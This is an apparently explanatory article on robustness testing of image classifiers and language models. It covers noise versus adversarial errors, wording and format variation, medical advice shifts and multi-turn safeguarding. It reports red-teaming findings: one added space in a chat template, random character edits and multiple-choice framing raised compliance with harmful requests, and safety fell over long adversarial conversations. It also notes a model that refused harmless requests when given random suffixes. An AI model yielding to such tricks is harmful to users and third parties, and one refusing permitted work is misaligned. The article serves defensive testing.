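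These are distances to the nearest error the search found, so the true distances may be shorter. For one ImageNet picture of a panda, the model labeled 0.1% of noisy copies as a miniature poodle. The formula put the nearest such error at a distance of 0.246, and a search for that label found one at 0.189. A search for any wrong label found an indri, a kind of lemur, at 0.024. The formula gives the right order of magnitude for many pictures, but it isn't reliable enough to use as a safety margin for a particular one.

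An earlier line of work asks how far a picture must move in a random direction before its label changes. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, showed that for linear classifiers this is larger than the worst-case distance by a factor proportional to √d, where d is the number of dimensions. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended the result to curved boundaries, provided the curvature is small. For ImageNet the factor is about 400. (It is larger than 167 because noise with a 1% error rate crosses the boundary only in the unluckiest 1% of draws.)

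They also considered an attacker with partial control, who can search for the worst change but only within m randomly chosen directions. The factor then falls to √(d/m). An attacker limited to 1% of the dimensions needs a change only ten times the minimum, and average results for four networks came within 10% of this prediction. Even a limited search therefore lets an attacker succeed with a much smaller change than random noise would need. Real restrictions are seldom random, though, so an attacker using a sticker or a lamp may need a smaller or larger change than the formula predicts.

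Random noise about the size of a successful attack rarely causes errors. In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) trained networks to tell pairs of CIFAR-10 classes apart and found a small successful attack on about 90% of test pictures. They tried 2,000 random changes on each of those pictures. At least one change caused an error on 0.17% of the pictures when the changes were up to twice the size of the attack, on 2.6% at five times the size, and on 41% at ten times. For two ImageNet networks, the shares at ten times the size were only 2.5% and 1.4%, which is consistent with noise having to be more than a hundred times larger than the attack to cause errors regularly.

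Sutton and colleagues also prove that if the boundary is flat and at distance D, a random change of size up to δ causes an error with probability at most ½(1 − D²/δ²)^(n/2). For CIFAR-10, with δ ten times D, the bound is about one in ten million per draw, or 0.02% over 2,000 draws, but the networks' actual failure rate was 41%. The attack searched along a single gradient direction, so it probably missed nearer errors in other directions. Curved boundaries could also explain the gap.

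### What each kind of training does to the other

If noise errors and attack errors belong to one set, training against either should help with both. Ford and colleagues found that it did, but unevenly. Training on noisy pictures mainly raised the level of noise a model could tolerate, though it also moved the nearest errors somewhat further away. Adversarial training also improved both, but had a larger effect on the distance to the nearest errors.

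*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 training methods across 229 models. Typical results for one network on CIFAR-10 appear below. AutoAttack is the standard set of attacks used by the RobustBench leaderboard. The noise changes each colour value by up to 0.03.

| Training | Correct on clean pictures | Still correct in noise, of those correct when clean | Correct under AutoAttack |
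|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 97.6% | 0% |
| On random noise | 94.2% | 99.1% | 0% |
| On attacks | 83.8% | 99.6% | 46.3% |

Training on noise gave no measurable protection against the attack, and *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) likewise describes the worst-case robustness of noise-trained models as near zero. This is compatible with the moderate gains that Ford and colleagues saw, because errors can move further away and still lie within the attacker's reach. By the linear formula, a 1% error rate under noise spread evenly between −γ and γ puts the nearest error about 1.3γ away, while an attacker who may change all 3,072 values by γ can travel 55γ.

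Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training gives robustness to noise "for free", and suggest that there may be little practical need for training aimed at noise. However, their noise column leaves out pictures that the model got wrong when clean. Multiplying it by clean accuracy roughly estimates the share of all pictures that the model gets right in noise, which is about 93% for both ordinary and noise training and 84% for adversarial training. Either of the first two is better for a user with slightly grainy photographs. With noise four times as strong, adversarial training does best, at roughly 80%, compared with 66% for noise training and 45% for ordinary training. The choice therefore depends on how noisy users' pictures are, which a team can check by looking at them.

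One of the other methods concentrates training on the noisy copies with the largest losses. Its model scored 33% against 20 steps of projected gradient descent but 0% against AutoAttack. A team that ran only the weaker attack would have believed that training on randomly sampled noise had provided some protection.

### ImageNet-C and named corruptions

Gaussian noise is only one of the things that happen to photographs. ImageNet-C, a benchmark by Hendrycks and Dietterich, applies 15 corruptions to ImageNet pictures at five levels of severity each. They include several kinds of noise and blur, weather such as snow and fog, and digital changes such as lower contrast, pixelation and JPEG compression. CIFAR-10-C does the same for CIFAR-10. Ford and colleagues report these accuracies on CIFAR-10-C, averaged over the five levels:

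| Corruption | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Noise training (σ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise, as in dim light | 59.3% | 82.8% | 91.8% |
| Glass blur | 51.1% | 80.2% | 79.6% |
| Fog | 90.4% | 72.7% | 71.5% |
| Contrast | 92.2% | 77.0% | 58.9% |
| All corruptions | 76.3% | 80.9% | 81.2% |

Adversarial training and noise training both improve average accuracy but make accuracy much worse under fog and contrast changes. At the most severe contrast setting, accuracy is 86% with ordinary training, 55% with adversarial training and 19% with noise training. On ImageNet, noise training similarly raised accuracy in Gaussian noise from 40% to 68% but lowered it in fog from 60% to 54%. Someone who buys a classifier for a roadside camera based on its average accuracy could get one that performs worse in fog than the model it replaced.

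*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) offers an explanation. Any picture is a sum of coarse patterns, such as broad areas of light and dark, and fine ones, such as texture and grain. Both kinds of training make a network much less sensitive to changes in the fine patterns and somewhat more sensitive to changes in the coarsest. Random noise alters patterns of every scale, whereas fog and low contrast mostly alter the coarse ones.

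*Causality-Driven Audits of Model Robustness* (2024) criticizes the benchmark for applying corruptions one at a time and at fixed levels, although in practice they often occur together. Ford and colleagues found by accident that image compression can also affect the results. A network trained on noise was 57% accurate on the strongest Gaussian noise when they added the noise in memory, but only 10% accurate on the published files, which the benchmark's makers had saved as JPEGs after adding the noise. People can hardly see the difference between the two versions. A tester should therefore pass corrupted pictures through the same compression and resizing as the product does, and say so in the results.

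### Where the two kinds of robustness come apart

Robustness to corruption depends on the type of corruption, as fog and contrast show. This may be why studies disagree about whether adversarial training improves it. *Label Augmentation for Neural Networks Robustness* (2024) cites two studies that found a positive correlation between adversarial robustness and corruption robustness, and one that found them to be independent.

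A network can also resist attacks within a bound but do worse than an ordinary network in noise. Mądry's team trained a handwritten-digit network on attacks. It was 78% accurate in Gaussian noise, while an ordinary network was 97% accurate. When random pixels were turned black or white, the figures were 28% and 81%. Mądry's network had learned to round each pixel towards black or white, which cancels small changes but not large ones. It also failed when Gilmer and colleagues altered the background or drew a line across the digit.

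More recently, *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) narrowed an internal layer of image models step by step. Accuracy on the corrupted images of CIFAR-10-C fell from 77% to 50%, and accuracy on clean images fell with it, while accuracy under attack stayed low. The paper takes this as evidence that vulnerability to attack is not just a lack of capacity. That may be so, but accuracy under attack started so low that it could not fall much further. The result is therefore stronger evidence that good performance on corrupted images doesn't protect against attack than that errors on corrupted images and errors under attack have separate causes.

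### Using noise as an early warning

A noise test needs only the model's labels, not its gradients, and anyone can repeat it. To check for errors within distance D, a tester can set the noise level σ to D/2.33 and see whether the model gets more than 1% of noisy copies wrong. If it does, and the boundary is roughly flat, an attacker can cause an error with a change no larger than D. Noise at this level looks far worse than the attack it stands in for, so a model that passes a test with noise of about the attack's own size can still be vulnerable to the attack.

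The test is also useful for checking a claimed defence. Ford and colleagues ran it on several published defences that other researchers had already broken. These defences had seemed to work because they made gradients useless to the attacker, but none had improved accuracy in noise. A buyer should be suspicious of a defence that fails this test, although the digit network shows that failing doesn't prove the defence worthless.

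A classifier that handles uploads from strangers needs to be tested against both random corruptions, such as noise, and deliberate attacks, even if it passes the corruption test. One that reads photographs from a company's own staff may need only the corruption test, with corruptions taken from the cameras they use. An attack search can find an error close to a given input, but it doesn't measure how often users will encounter errors. Random sampling can estimate that frequency but can miss the nearby error, so neither test can replace the other.

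### Why text is different

The derivation depends on adding up tiny changes in many dimensions, but tokens can't change in tiny steps. One can add Gaussian noise to a language model's embeddings, but the result almost never corresponds to anything a user could type. A small edit to the text can also break the assumption that the correct label stays the same. For example, deleting "not" from an instruction reverses its meaning.

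*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018) proves a result for discrete inputs whose parts are drawn independently, measuring distance by the number of positions changed. If a classifier's error rate stays constant as the input length n grows, typical inputs are within a number of changes proportional to √n of an error. Ignoring the constant of proportionality, that is 100 tokens in a document of 10,000, or 1%, but four or five in a prompt of 20, which is enough to make it a different prompt. The theorem doesn't apply directly to real text, because the words in it depend heavily on one another.

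When a language model samples its output, each prompt has some probability of eliciting a failure, so the error set is less clearly defined. A failure under random misspelling still proves that failures exist near the original request, and a test that finds none does not rule them out. But no known formula converts a 1% failure rate under random typing errors into the number of edits an attacker would need, so testers have to measure the two separately.

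## Testing ordinary variation in wording and format

People misspell words, leave out spaces, write in a second language and paste in material in whatever order they copied it. None of this should change the answer they get. A tester can check this by sending a request and a varied copy of it, then comparing the replies. But a model that samples its output may give different answers to the same text, so the test has to separate the effect of the variation from chance.

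### Building the pairs

The variations should come from the product's own logs. A tester can read a few hundred messages to find out how often users make typing errors, leave odd spacing, write in dialect, rely on machine translation, change the order of pasted material or ask for a particular answer format. These frequencies matter as much as the types of variation. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered between 5% and 30% of the words in each prompt. If a product's users misspell 2% of words, a result at 30% is of little use to its developers.

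The tester then makes a copy of each request with one kind of variation. A program can insert typing errors at the observed rate, but people should write the dialect and the rewordings. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o paraphrase benchmark questions and found that open models sometimes did slightly better on the paraphrases. One explanation they offer is that a language model standardises the wording, which would make the copy easier than what a hurried person would type.

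Someone also has to check whether the meaning changed within each pair. Romanou and colleagues accept a variation if the correct answer stays the same and the question keeps everything needed to reach it, and 99.8% of the cases they checked met that standard. Variations are more likely to change the meaning of real material than of benchmark questions. A single typo can turn 15 mg into 25 mg, and moving the newest e-mail in a thread can hide that it replaced the others. The tester should drop such pairs or give them a new correct answer.

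The tester sends each version to the model several times, in fresh conversations and with the product's normal settings. The tester should preferably alternate between versions, so that an update halfway through the test doesn't affect only one of them. Whoever judges the replies should compare them all with the original request, without knowing which version produced each one. The tester reports every version, not only the ones that caused problems.

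### A worked example

Suppose a clinic's assistant reads patients' messages and advises either an appointment or care at home. The tester has 200 messages from patients who all need an appointment, according to a clinician. Each message has a copy with typing errors, and the tester collects two replies to each version.

| Replies compared | From appointment to home | From home to appointment | All changes |
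|---|---|---|---|
| First and second reply to the original | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| First and second reply to the copy | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| First reply to the original, first reply to the copy | 19 | 7 | 26 |

Replies to identical text differed 12 times in one version and 16 in the other, so chance accounts for about 14 of the 26 changes in the last row, and the typing errors account for the other 12. A tester who looked only at that row might wrongly report that typing errors changed the advice for 13% of patients.

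The direction of the changes shows whether patients are worse off. In the last row, 19 patients lost a correct recommendation and 7 gained one, so wrong answers rose by 12. If typing errors had no effect, losses and gains would be equally likely, and a split at least as uneven as 19 to 7 would occur about 3% of the time. A split of 13 to 13 would have left the assistant's accuracy unchanged, but the typing errors would still have altered the advice for about a dozen people.

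The arithmetic behind this is short. For one message, let p be the probability of advice to stay at home when the patient spells correctly, and q the probability with typing errors. Then

chance that two replies to the original differ = 2p(1 − p)

chance that two replies to the copy differ = 2q(1 − q)

chance that a reply to the original and one to the copy differ = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

Subtracting the average of the first two from the third leaves (p − q)², which is zero only if the wording makes no difference. The difference between the two directions of change is q − p.

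Resampling only the original takes less computation but can miss an effect. The third quantity minus the first is (q − p)(1 − 2p), which is zero when p is one half, whatever q is. If the model was already giving each answer half the time for a patient, and typing errors make it always give the wrong one, the expected number of changes stays the same. The direction count would still show the problem, unless opposite changes on other messages cancelled it.

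Two replies per version are enough to detect an effect over the whole set but not to find the messages responsible. The same totals could come from 12 messages that switched completely, or from about 48 messages whose probability of a wrong answer rose by 0.5 for three-quarters of them and fell by 0.5 for the rest. Ten replies per version would usually distinguish these cases. For confidence intervals, the tester should resample whole messages rather than single replies, because replies to the same message are related.

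### Harmful requests with random changes

In 2024, two teams studied whether a hostile user could get models to comply with harmful requests through changes in wording or format that nobody had optimised for that purpose.

Lin, Brown and colleagues (2024) found the effect described in *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment* by accident. An error in another experiment had added a space to the end of a chat template, the fixed text that software puts around a user's message before the model reads it. They then added the space deliberately and tested eight open models on 100 harmful requests.

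| Model | Harmful replies, normal template | Harmful replies, one space added |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 3% | 100% |
| Guanaco 7B | 36% | 100% |
| Falcon 7B | 73% | 84% |
| ChatGLM 6B | 8% | 62% |
| Mistral 7B | 21% | 58% |
| MPT 7B | 15% | 21% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 0% |

The rates in the last column need to be compared with those in the middle one. Falcon, for example, complied 84% of the time with the space, but it already complied 73% of the time without it. Lin and colleagues counted any reply without a refusal phrase as harmful. When they read 80 replies themselves, they agreed with that method on 74.

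The researchers attribute this to how models split text into tokens. A space usually shares a token with the word after it, so a space rarely has its own token in training text, and when it does, a number most often follows. Six of the eight models therefore tended to begin a numbered list instead of refusing. To test this explanation, the researchers trained two copies of Vicuna on the same 1,000 instructions, adding a space at the start of each example for only one copy. When the template included the extra space, the copy trained with it gave harmful replies 23% of the time, compared with 99% for the other copy.

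Users can't normally make this change, because the product's software writes the template. But an engineer can easily make it by mistake and may not notice it in a long template. A release check should compare the deployed template character by character with the one used in training. This check is worth doing even though these models are several generations old.

Vega, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Monkeys at Play*, tested 17 models on 450 harmful requests, each in 25 randomly altered versions. The alterations either inserted one random string or edited, inserted or deleted characters at scattered positions, affecting about 5% of the request's length. To limit false alarms, they counted a request as a success only if the share of compliant replies passed a threshold, which they set using human labels for 1,220 cases.

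With each model always choosing its most probable next token, scattered changes raised the success rate by at least 10 points for nearly all the models. Inserted strings did less. Larger models tended to be safer, but not reliably: Qwen 2 with 1.5 billion parameters did much better than the version with 0.5 billion, while Phi 3 Medium did worse than Phi 3 Mini. Storing the weights at 8-bit precision made little difference, whereas 4-bit precision raised the success rate against Llama 3 by 10.5 points. (Compression also changes behaviour without any change to the prompt and needs its own test.)

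The most informative experiment varied the sampling temperature, which controls how random the output is. At temperature zero, a model gives the same reply each time a user repeats an unaltered request, while 25 altered versions give the user 25 different chances to succeed. When Vega and colleagues raised the temperature, repeating an unaltered request 25 times also gave 25 different chances. The success rate of unaltered requests rose, and adding random changes mostly reduced it. Deleting characters still helped against Llama 2, Llama 3 and Phi 3. For the other models, much of the apparent effect of misspelling at temperature zero probably came from the extra attempts.

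Random text can also cause unwanted refusals. R2D2, the model trained against GCG suffixes, refused more harmless requests as Vega and colleagues lengthened a random suffix, up to about 25 characters. In a test that used only harmful requests, refusals caused by the suffix would have counted as good behaviour.

### The same request as a multiple-choice question

Format can matter more than spelling. For *When Choices Become Risks*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) wrote 300 harmful questions in Chinese, each with four harmful answers to choose from, and had them translated into English and proofread by native speakers. They put each question to 14 models in seven formats, from an open question to a forced choice with a request for reasons, a procedure or a better method. Giving only the letter of an option did not count as a failure.

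Success rates generally peaked when the prompt asked the model to choose an option and explain why. GPT-4o's rate rose from 1.0% on the open questions in Chinese to 31.0%, and DeepSeek V3.2's rose from 0% to 72.3%. The table gives the highest rate in any format for five of the models.

| Model | Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.7% | 4.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.7% | 4.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 43.3% | 34.7% |
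| Qwen3-Max | 65.7% | 66.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 72.3% | 96.7% |

All of these models now have newer versions. The models tested differed so much that a developer can't infer anything about one model from the average. The effect of language also varied, with translation into English raising the rate for DeepSeek and lowering it for Gemini.

The comparison changes more than the format. The multiple-choice version supplies four harmful ideas that the open question lacks, and it asks for reasons, which the judge can count even though it would not have counted a bare letter. Under a stricter measure, which required usable procedures or information that makes the harm substantially easier to carry out, the average rate still rose from about 5% to over 50% in both languages. Asking for a full procedure then lowered the rates for many models, perhaps because it made the harm more obvious.

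Chen and colleagues describe an attacker who picks this format on purpose. A developer can accidentally create the same conditions by making a model choose one of four labels on a form or in a moderation queue. Adding either an option to refuse or a safety instruction at the start cut the attack's success rate to nearly zero for several of the more capable models. For a product with fixed answers, testers should therefore run each harmful item with and without a "none of these" option, and check that the software accepts that answer.

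### Patient messages

In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) tested language models on ordinary health questions. They took 61 summaries of cancer patients, each with a question from the patient, and 147 health questions from Reddit, and altered each in nine ways. Some changes were mechanical, such as typing errors, extra spaces or capital letters throughout. Others changed or removed the patient's gender, or made the tone more uncertain or more colourful. GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3 and a medical model called Palmyra-Med each answered every version three times. The smaller Llama 3 model then classified all the replies, including its own, by whether they advised managing the problem at home, visiting a clinician, or using a resource such as a test.

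Gourabathina and colleagues also measured how much the advice changed when they resampled the original messages, and subtracted that amount. The table shows the remaining change in percentage points. The last two columns include only changes that were wrong according to a clinician's answer.

| Change to the message | Any change in home-care advice | Wrongly switched to home care | Wrongly dropped a visit |
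|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 5.9 | 3.6 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.8 | 1.1 (not significant) |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.1 | 2.4 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 4.6 | 2.9 |
| Average of all nine | 7.3 | 4.1 | 2.7 |

Overall accuracy did not change, so a test that compared only accuracy would have passed all four models. The harm was in the direction of the errors. Gourabathina, quoted in Medical Economics' *Even a small typo can throw off AI medical advice*, calls failing to recommend a needed visit "much more harmful than doing the opposite". Averaged over the nine input changes, the rate at which advice on visiting a clinician changed rose by 2.8 points, and the rate at which it changed towards less care rose by 3.8. If both rates are shares of all cases, changes in advice towards more care became less common.

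The results for spacing and letter case are the most convincing, because those changes carry no medical information. The results for tone are less clear, because a doctor might reasonably treat a dramatic description as a sign of distress, or an uncertain one as a reason to ask more questions, so some change in the advice could be legitimate. A language model also wrote the tonal versions, which were longer than the originals. The clinicians' answers covered 80% of the cancer cases and 60% of the Reddit posts. All four models are old.

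When the messages contained extra spaces, the models made about 7% more errors for female patients than for male patients. A tester with a large enough sample should therefore break the changes down by group as well as by direction.

In a second experiment, the same team measured diagnostic accuracy on 1,333 cases from medical examinations and dermatology, some of them presented as simulated conversations. Accuracy fell by roughly 7 points on average in each of four settings. It is a little odd that swapping the patient's gender, adding typing errors and removing capital letters all lowered accuracy by about the same amount. Perhaps the models react alike to anything unusual, but the way the team prepared or scored the altered files could also produce similar drops. A tester can check for this by passing some originals through the same software unchanged.

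### Typing errors on newer models

Zhu and colleagues tested more recent models on reading, common-sense and arithmetic questions. With an error in one word out of ten, GPT-5.4's average accuracy fell from 90.8% to 81.5% for neighbouring-key errors and to 85.8% for swapped letters. The drop for neighbouring-key errors was larger with high reasoning effort, from 90.5% to 75.8%. Filler words such as "um" and "you know" had little effect on the open models, which suggests that prompt length was not the main problem.

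One explanation for why typos lower accuracy is that a misspelling breaks a familiar word into rare tokens, which draw the model's attention away from the rest of the question. The evidence for this is mixed. On 500 arithmetic questions, Llama 3.1 got 64.2% right with neighbouring-key errors and 66.2% with neutral padding that matched the token count, a difference of ten questions. Swapped letters broke up the words just as much, but the model got 68.2% right, close to its 69.4% on clean text. A regression over 4,160 cases gives the explanation stronger support. Spell-checking the prompt did not reliably restore accuracy.

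Performance fell most on arithmetic, where numbers contributed most to the failures. Checking that a change preserves meaning matters here because a swap that turns 48 into 84 changes the correct answer. Any such pairs would make a model look more fragile than it is.

Romanou and colleagues compared four kinds of variation on six multiple-choice benchmarks. The table shows the accuracy lost under the most damaging variation of each kind, averaged over the benchmarks.

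| Model | Typing errors, spacing, split or merged words | Padding with spaces, quotation marks or new lines | Added context, such as a persona | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 1.9% | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3% | 0.8% | 4.8% | 5.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5% | 6.7% | 1.9% | 0.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4% | 21.6% | 14.8% | 0.0% |

Each figure comes from the worst variation in its group, so ordinary losses are smaller. Typing errors alone lowered Opus 4.5's score on the MMLU benchmark by about 2%. Still, stray characters that people would hardly notice lowered the small Llama model's score by more than a fifth, though they had very little effect on the two commercial models. Software that assembles prompts often adds this kind of padding, so it is worth testing wherever a product uses a small model.

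To estimate how much wording matters overall, Romanou and colleagues split the variance of the results into two parts:

Var(Y) = V_item + V_prompt

Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. V_item reflects how much questions differ in difficulty, and V_prompt reflects how much the result for one question varies between versions. For some models, V_prompt made up as much as half the total. But each version ran only once, so V_prompt also includes any randomness in the output. The paper therefore treats it as an upper limit on the effect of changing the version. Running each version several times, as in the clinic example, would separate that effect from the randomness.

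*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, a thesis by Maloyan (2026), defines "input sequence variations" as prompt injections, triggers planted during training and attacks on agents. It does not cover ordinary variation in wording and format, though its title suggests that it does.

Developers who find a problem can try rewriting a weak system prompt, which may improve both its average score and its stability. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026) analysed 132,000 prompt variations and found that prompts with higher average scores were also more stable under changes of style. Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, propose a short round of further training to correct the average shift that rewording causes inside a model, and identify conditions under which it doesn't help. After either change, the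 system needs a new test with fresh pairs.

### Is the model unstable, or the scoring?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity to wording and format comes from crude scoring. They tested seven models on questions from six benchmarks, using 12 templates that differed in instructions and answer format. On the science questions of ARC-Challenge, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates when a program compared the probabilities the model gave to each option. The standard deviation was 28 points, but it fell to half a point when a language model judged Gemma's written answers instead. The ranking of the four open models also became much more consistent across templates.

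This is a strong objection to many older results. For example, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a 45-point gap between the best and worst prompts for one Llama 2 model. Such a gap depends on the scoring method, and it tends to grow with the number of prompts tried because it compares the two extremes.

Individual answers can still change when average accuracy is stable. Hua and colleagues had people check the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. For 27% of the questions, at least one template changed whether the answer was right. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the figure was 48%. The models always chose the most probable token, so sampling didn't cause these changes, which mostly cancelled out in the average.

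Hua and colleagues take the same figures as evidence of stability, which is fair for ranking models on a benchmark. The 27% also overstates the variation one user would see. If only one of 12 templates gives a different result, two templates drawn at random disagree just a sixth of the time. Even so, a patient asks once, in one wording, and is not helped when the model answers another patient's wording correctly.

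The newer results partly agree with Hua and colleagues. Their templates changed the instructions around a question but not the question itself, and Romanou and colleagues likewise found that paraphrasing did little harm to most models, though GPT-5 was an exception. The larger losses came from damage to the words themselves. Some of those losses may be due to scoring. For arithmetic, Zhu and colleagues extracted the number after a fixed marker, so a model that got the right answer but omitted the marker could have lost the point.

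The paired design removes scoring errors that affect both versions equally, but not errors that affect only one. If a judge wrongly marks 5% of all replies as harmful, the error affects both versions, and comparing two replies to the same text shows how much disagreement it causes. Suppose instead that the original asks for the answer as a letter, the copy asks for a sentence, and the scoring program recognises only letters. Both replies to the original will score well and both replies to the copy will score badly, which looks the same as a real effect.

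The remedy is to read the pairs that changed. In the clinic example there are 26, which takes perhaps half an hour. Reading a similar number of unchanged pairs will show whether the judge is missing changes. When replies are essays or long summaries, two readers may disagree about whether a change matters, so the failure criterion has to define in advance which changes count.

An answer that software misreads can also be a real failure. If a clinic's booking software looks for the word "appointment" and the assistant writes "please come in tomorrow", the patient gets no booking, even if the advice is sound. A tester should score such a product separately on what the reply means and on what the software does with it.

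## Testing ordinary tasks that can end in harm

A harmless, sincere and correctly spelled request can still lead to harm. For example, a chatbot asked how to clean up a disk might suggest a command that deletes files the user needs. An agent might run the command without showing it to the user. Tests that start from forbidden requests don't cover this case, and comparing the replies to two wordings of a request can miss it, because both replies may contain the same bad command.

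Bullwinkel and colleagues give no argument for their view that harmful output is "probably worse" when a benign user stumbles on it than when an attacker forces it, but there are reasons to agree. A benign user may not notice that anything is wrong, while an attacker knows what they asked for and could often have found it elsewhere. Most products also have far more benign users than attackers. The claim is less convincing when the output endangers someone other than the user. Instructions for making a poison are more dangerous when given to someone who was looking for them than to a student who didn't want them. Accidental failures therefore deserve priority mainly where they would hurt the user, as with medical advice, self-harm or lost files.

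### Users in distress

Microsoft's testers held multi-turn conversations in which they played users such as someone who had lost a loved one, someone seeking mental health advice and someone who intended self-harm. In early 2025 they were working with specialists in psychology, sociology and medicine to write guidelines for such tests. The guidelines set out the scenario, give examples of acceptable and risky replies, and grade the possible harm to the user by severity. Bullwinkel and colleagues report no failure rates for these conversations. They want people to judge the replies because they think only people can assess the full range of ways a user might interpret them.

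It matters that the conversations had several turns. OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* in August 2025, after what it called heartbreaking cases of people using ChatGPT in acute crises. TechRadar's *ChatGPT is getting better at knowing when you need real human support* quotes OpenAI's admission that ChatGPT may correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first but give an answer that breaks its safeguards "after many messages over a long period of time".

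Two months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) claimed that an update had cut unsatisfactory replies by 65% to 80%. The Decoder reported that OpenAI also claimed over 95% reliability in longer and harder conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) reported further gains in cases where the risk becomes clear only gradually. In long conversations, it reported that safe responses improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others.

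The May announcement gives no starting rates. If 50% means one and a half times as many safe responses, the earlier model responded safely in at most two-thirds of the self-harm cases, since the new rate can't exceed 100%. That conflicts with the 95% claim unless the tests differed, and OpenAI says it designed the newer tests around challenging cases. A buyer who sees either figure should ask how the user in the test revealed the problem.

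### The same signs, together or spread out

For *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026) wrote one everyday conversation in which a user asks for help with tasks such as a message to a friend and a meal. They added five passing remarks that suggest depression, psychosis or domestic abuse without stating a crisis, such as an apology for being slow after sleeping badly. In one version, all five remarks appear in the user's 21st message. In the other, they appear at turns 1, 6, 11, 16 and 21. Both versions are the same length, so length can't explain differences in the assistants' responses.

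Three community mental health support workers helped write the remarks, at three levels of seriousness for each of the three problems. The scale for replies had five steps: no acknowledgement, sympathy only, a gentle suggestion to seek support, a firm instruction to seek it, and putting the user's safety before the task. Two of the support workers independently chose the reply they would expect in each case. They agreed in 15 of 18 cases, and the researchers used the lower standard where they differed. Spreading the remarks out changed only one worker's expectation in one scenario.

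| Model | Met the standard, remarks together | Met the standard, remarks spread out | Suggested any support, remarks spread out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% | 71% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% | 31% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% | 91% |

The 3% for GPT-5.5 depends heavily on the standard, which asked for more than a gentle suggestion in eight of the nine scenarios. But the model suggested some support every time when the remarks came together, so the fall to 71% is real on the milder criterion too. Peart and colleagues also compared replies without choosing a cutoff, using

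δ = P(A > B) − P(A < B)

where A is the strength of a random reply to the remarks together and B the strength of one to the remarks spread out. A value of 0 means no tendency either way, and 1 means that A is always stronger. The results ran from 0.09 for Claude Sonnet 5 to 0.75 for Grok 4.3.

The study scored only the reply at turn 21. A model that urged the user to see a doctor at turn 16 and then helped with dinner at turn 21 would score the same as one that never gave a warning. This may explain some of the gap, so a tester who repeats the experiment should also record the strongest response at any turn. A Claude model judged the replies, which might seem to favour the two Claude models tested, but its scores closely matched those of a researcher who scored 80 replies without knowing how the user had delivered the remarks. The models ran without a system prompt and with reasoning switched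 off, so the figures don't describe ChatGPT or any other finished product.

Peart and colleagues also ran the conversation with the worrying remarks removed. Without this control, a model that told everyone who asked about pasta to see a doctor would get full marks.

The length of a conversation may itself contribute to harm. In a study summarised by Peart and colleagues, Kalinich and colleagues inserted statements about suicide after 0 to 200 turns of real therapy transcripts and found that models flagged them less reliably the later they appeared. In another study that Peart and colleagues describe, Liu and colleagues gave three assistants the same messages in three ways. The assistants intervened appropriately in 87.5% of cases when one prompt held all the messages, 50.0% when the messages formed a five-turn conversation, and 41.7% when each message was sent separately. However, the combined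 prompt also told the assistant to consider every earlier statement, which may explain part of its higher rate.

In both studies the worrying material comes from the user, but the assistant's own replies can also add up to harm. *AI Psychosis* (2026) reports that individually harmless replies can together reinforce a user's delusions, although adjusting the model's replies during the conversation reduced the effect. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) tested nine chatbots on simulated users and found that risk typically built up over several turns rather than coming from a single catastrophic reply. *The Slow Drift of Support* (2026) uses simulated patients to look for one way this might happen, in which steady comfort makes a person dependent on the chatbot. A judge that sees one reply at a time would pass most of these conversations, so the failure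 criterion has to apply to the whole transcript.

Models can also become less safe under sustained pressure from hostile users. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) tested three open models by having a second copy of each repeatedly press it for forbidden medical advice or weapons information. The share of safe replies fell from 85–100% at the first turn to 15–44% by the 51st reply. An automatic classifier rated the simulated attacker's messages as safer over time, but the replies kept getting less safe. Salmani and Lewis suspect that the model's own earlier concessions, which stay in the conversation, make further ones more likely. Conversations with benign users lack this history of pressure, so these rates are weak evidence of how often ordinary long conversations go wrong.

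### Unwanted additions and wrong guesses

Harm can also appear in the first reply to a plain question. SecLens, the search method that Chen and colleagues built around a benign user, looks for two kinds. A verbose response answers the question adequately and then adds something harmful, such as a risky command. In speculative advice, the model guesses at an intention the user never stated and acts on the guess. For verbose responses, the search tries to find the request x that maximises

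log P(G ⊕ R | x)

where G is the shortest adequate answer, R is the harmful addition, and ⊕ means that one follows the other. Commercial models don't give out this probability for a whole reply, so in practice another model scores each reply.

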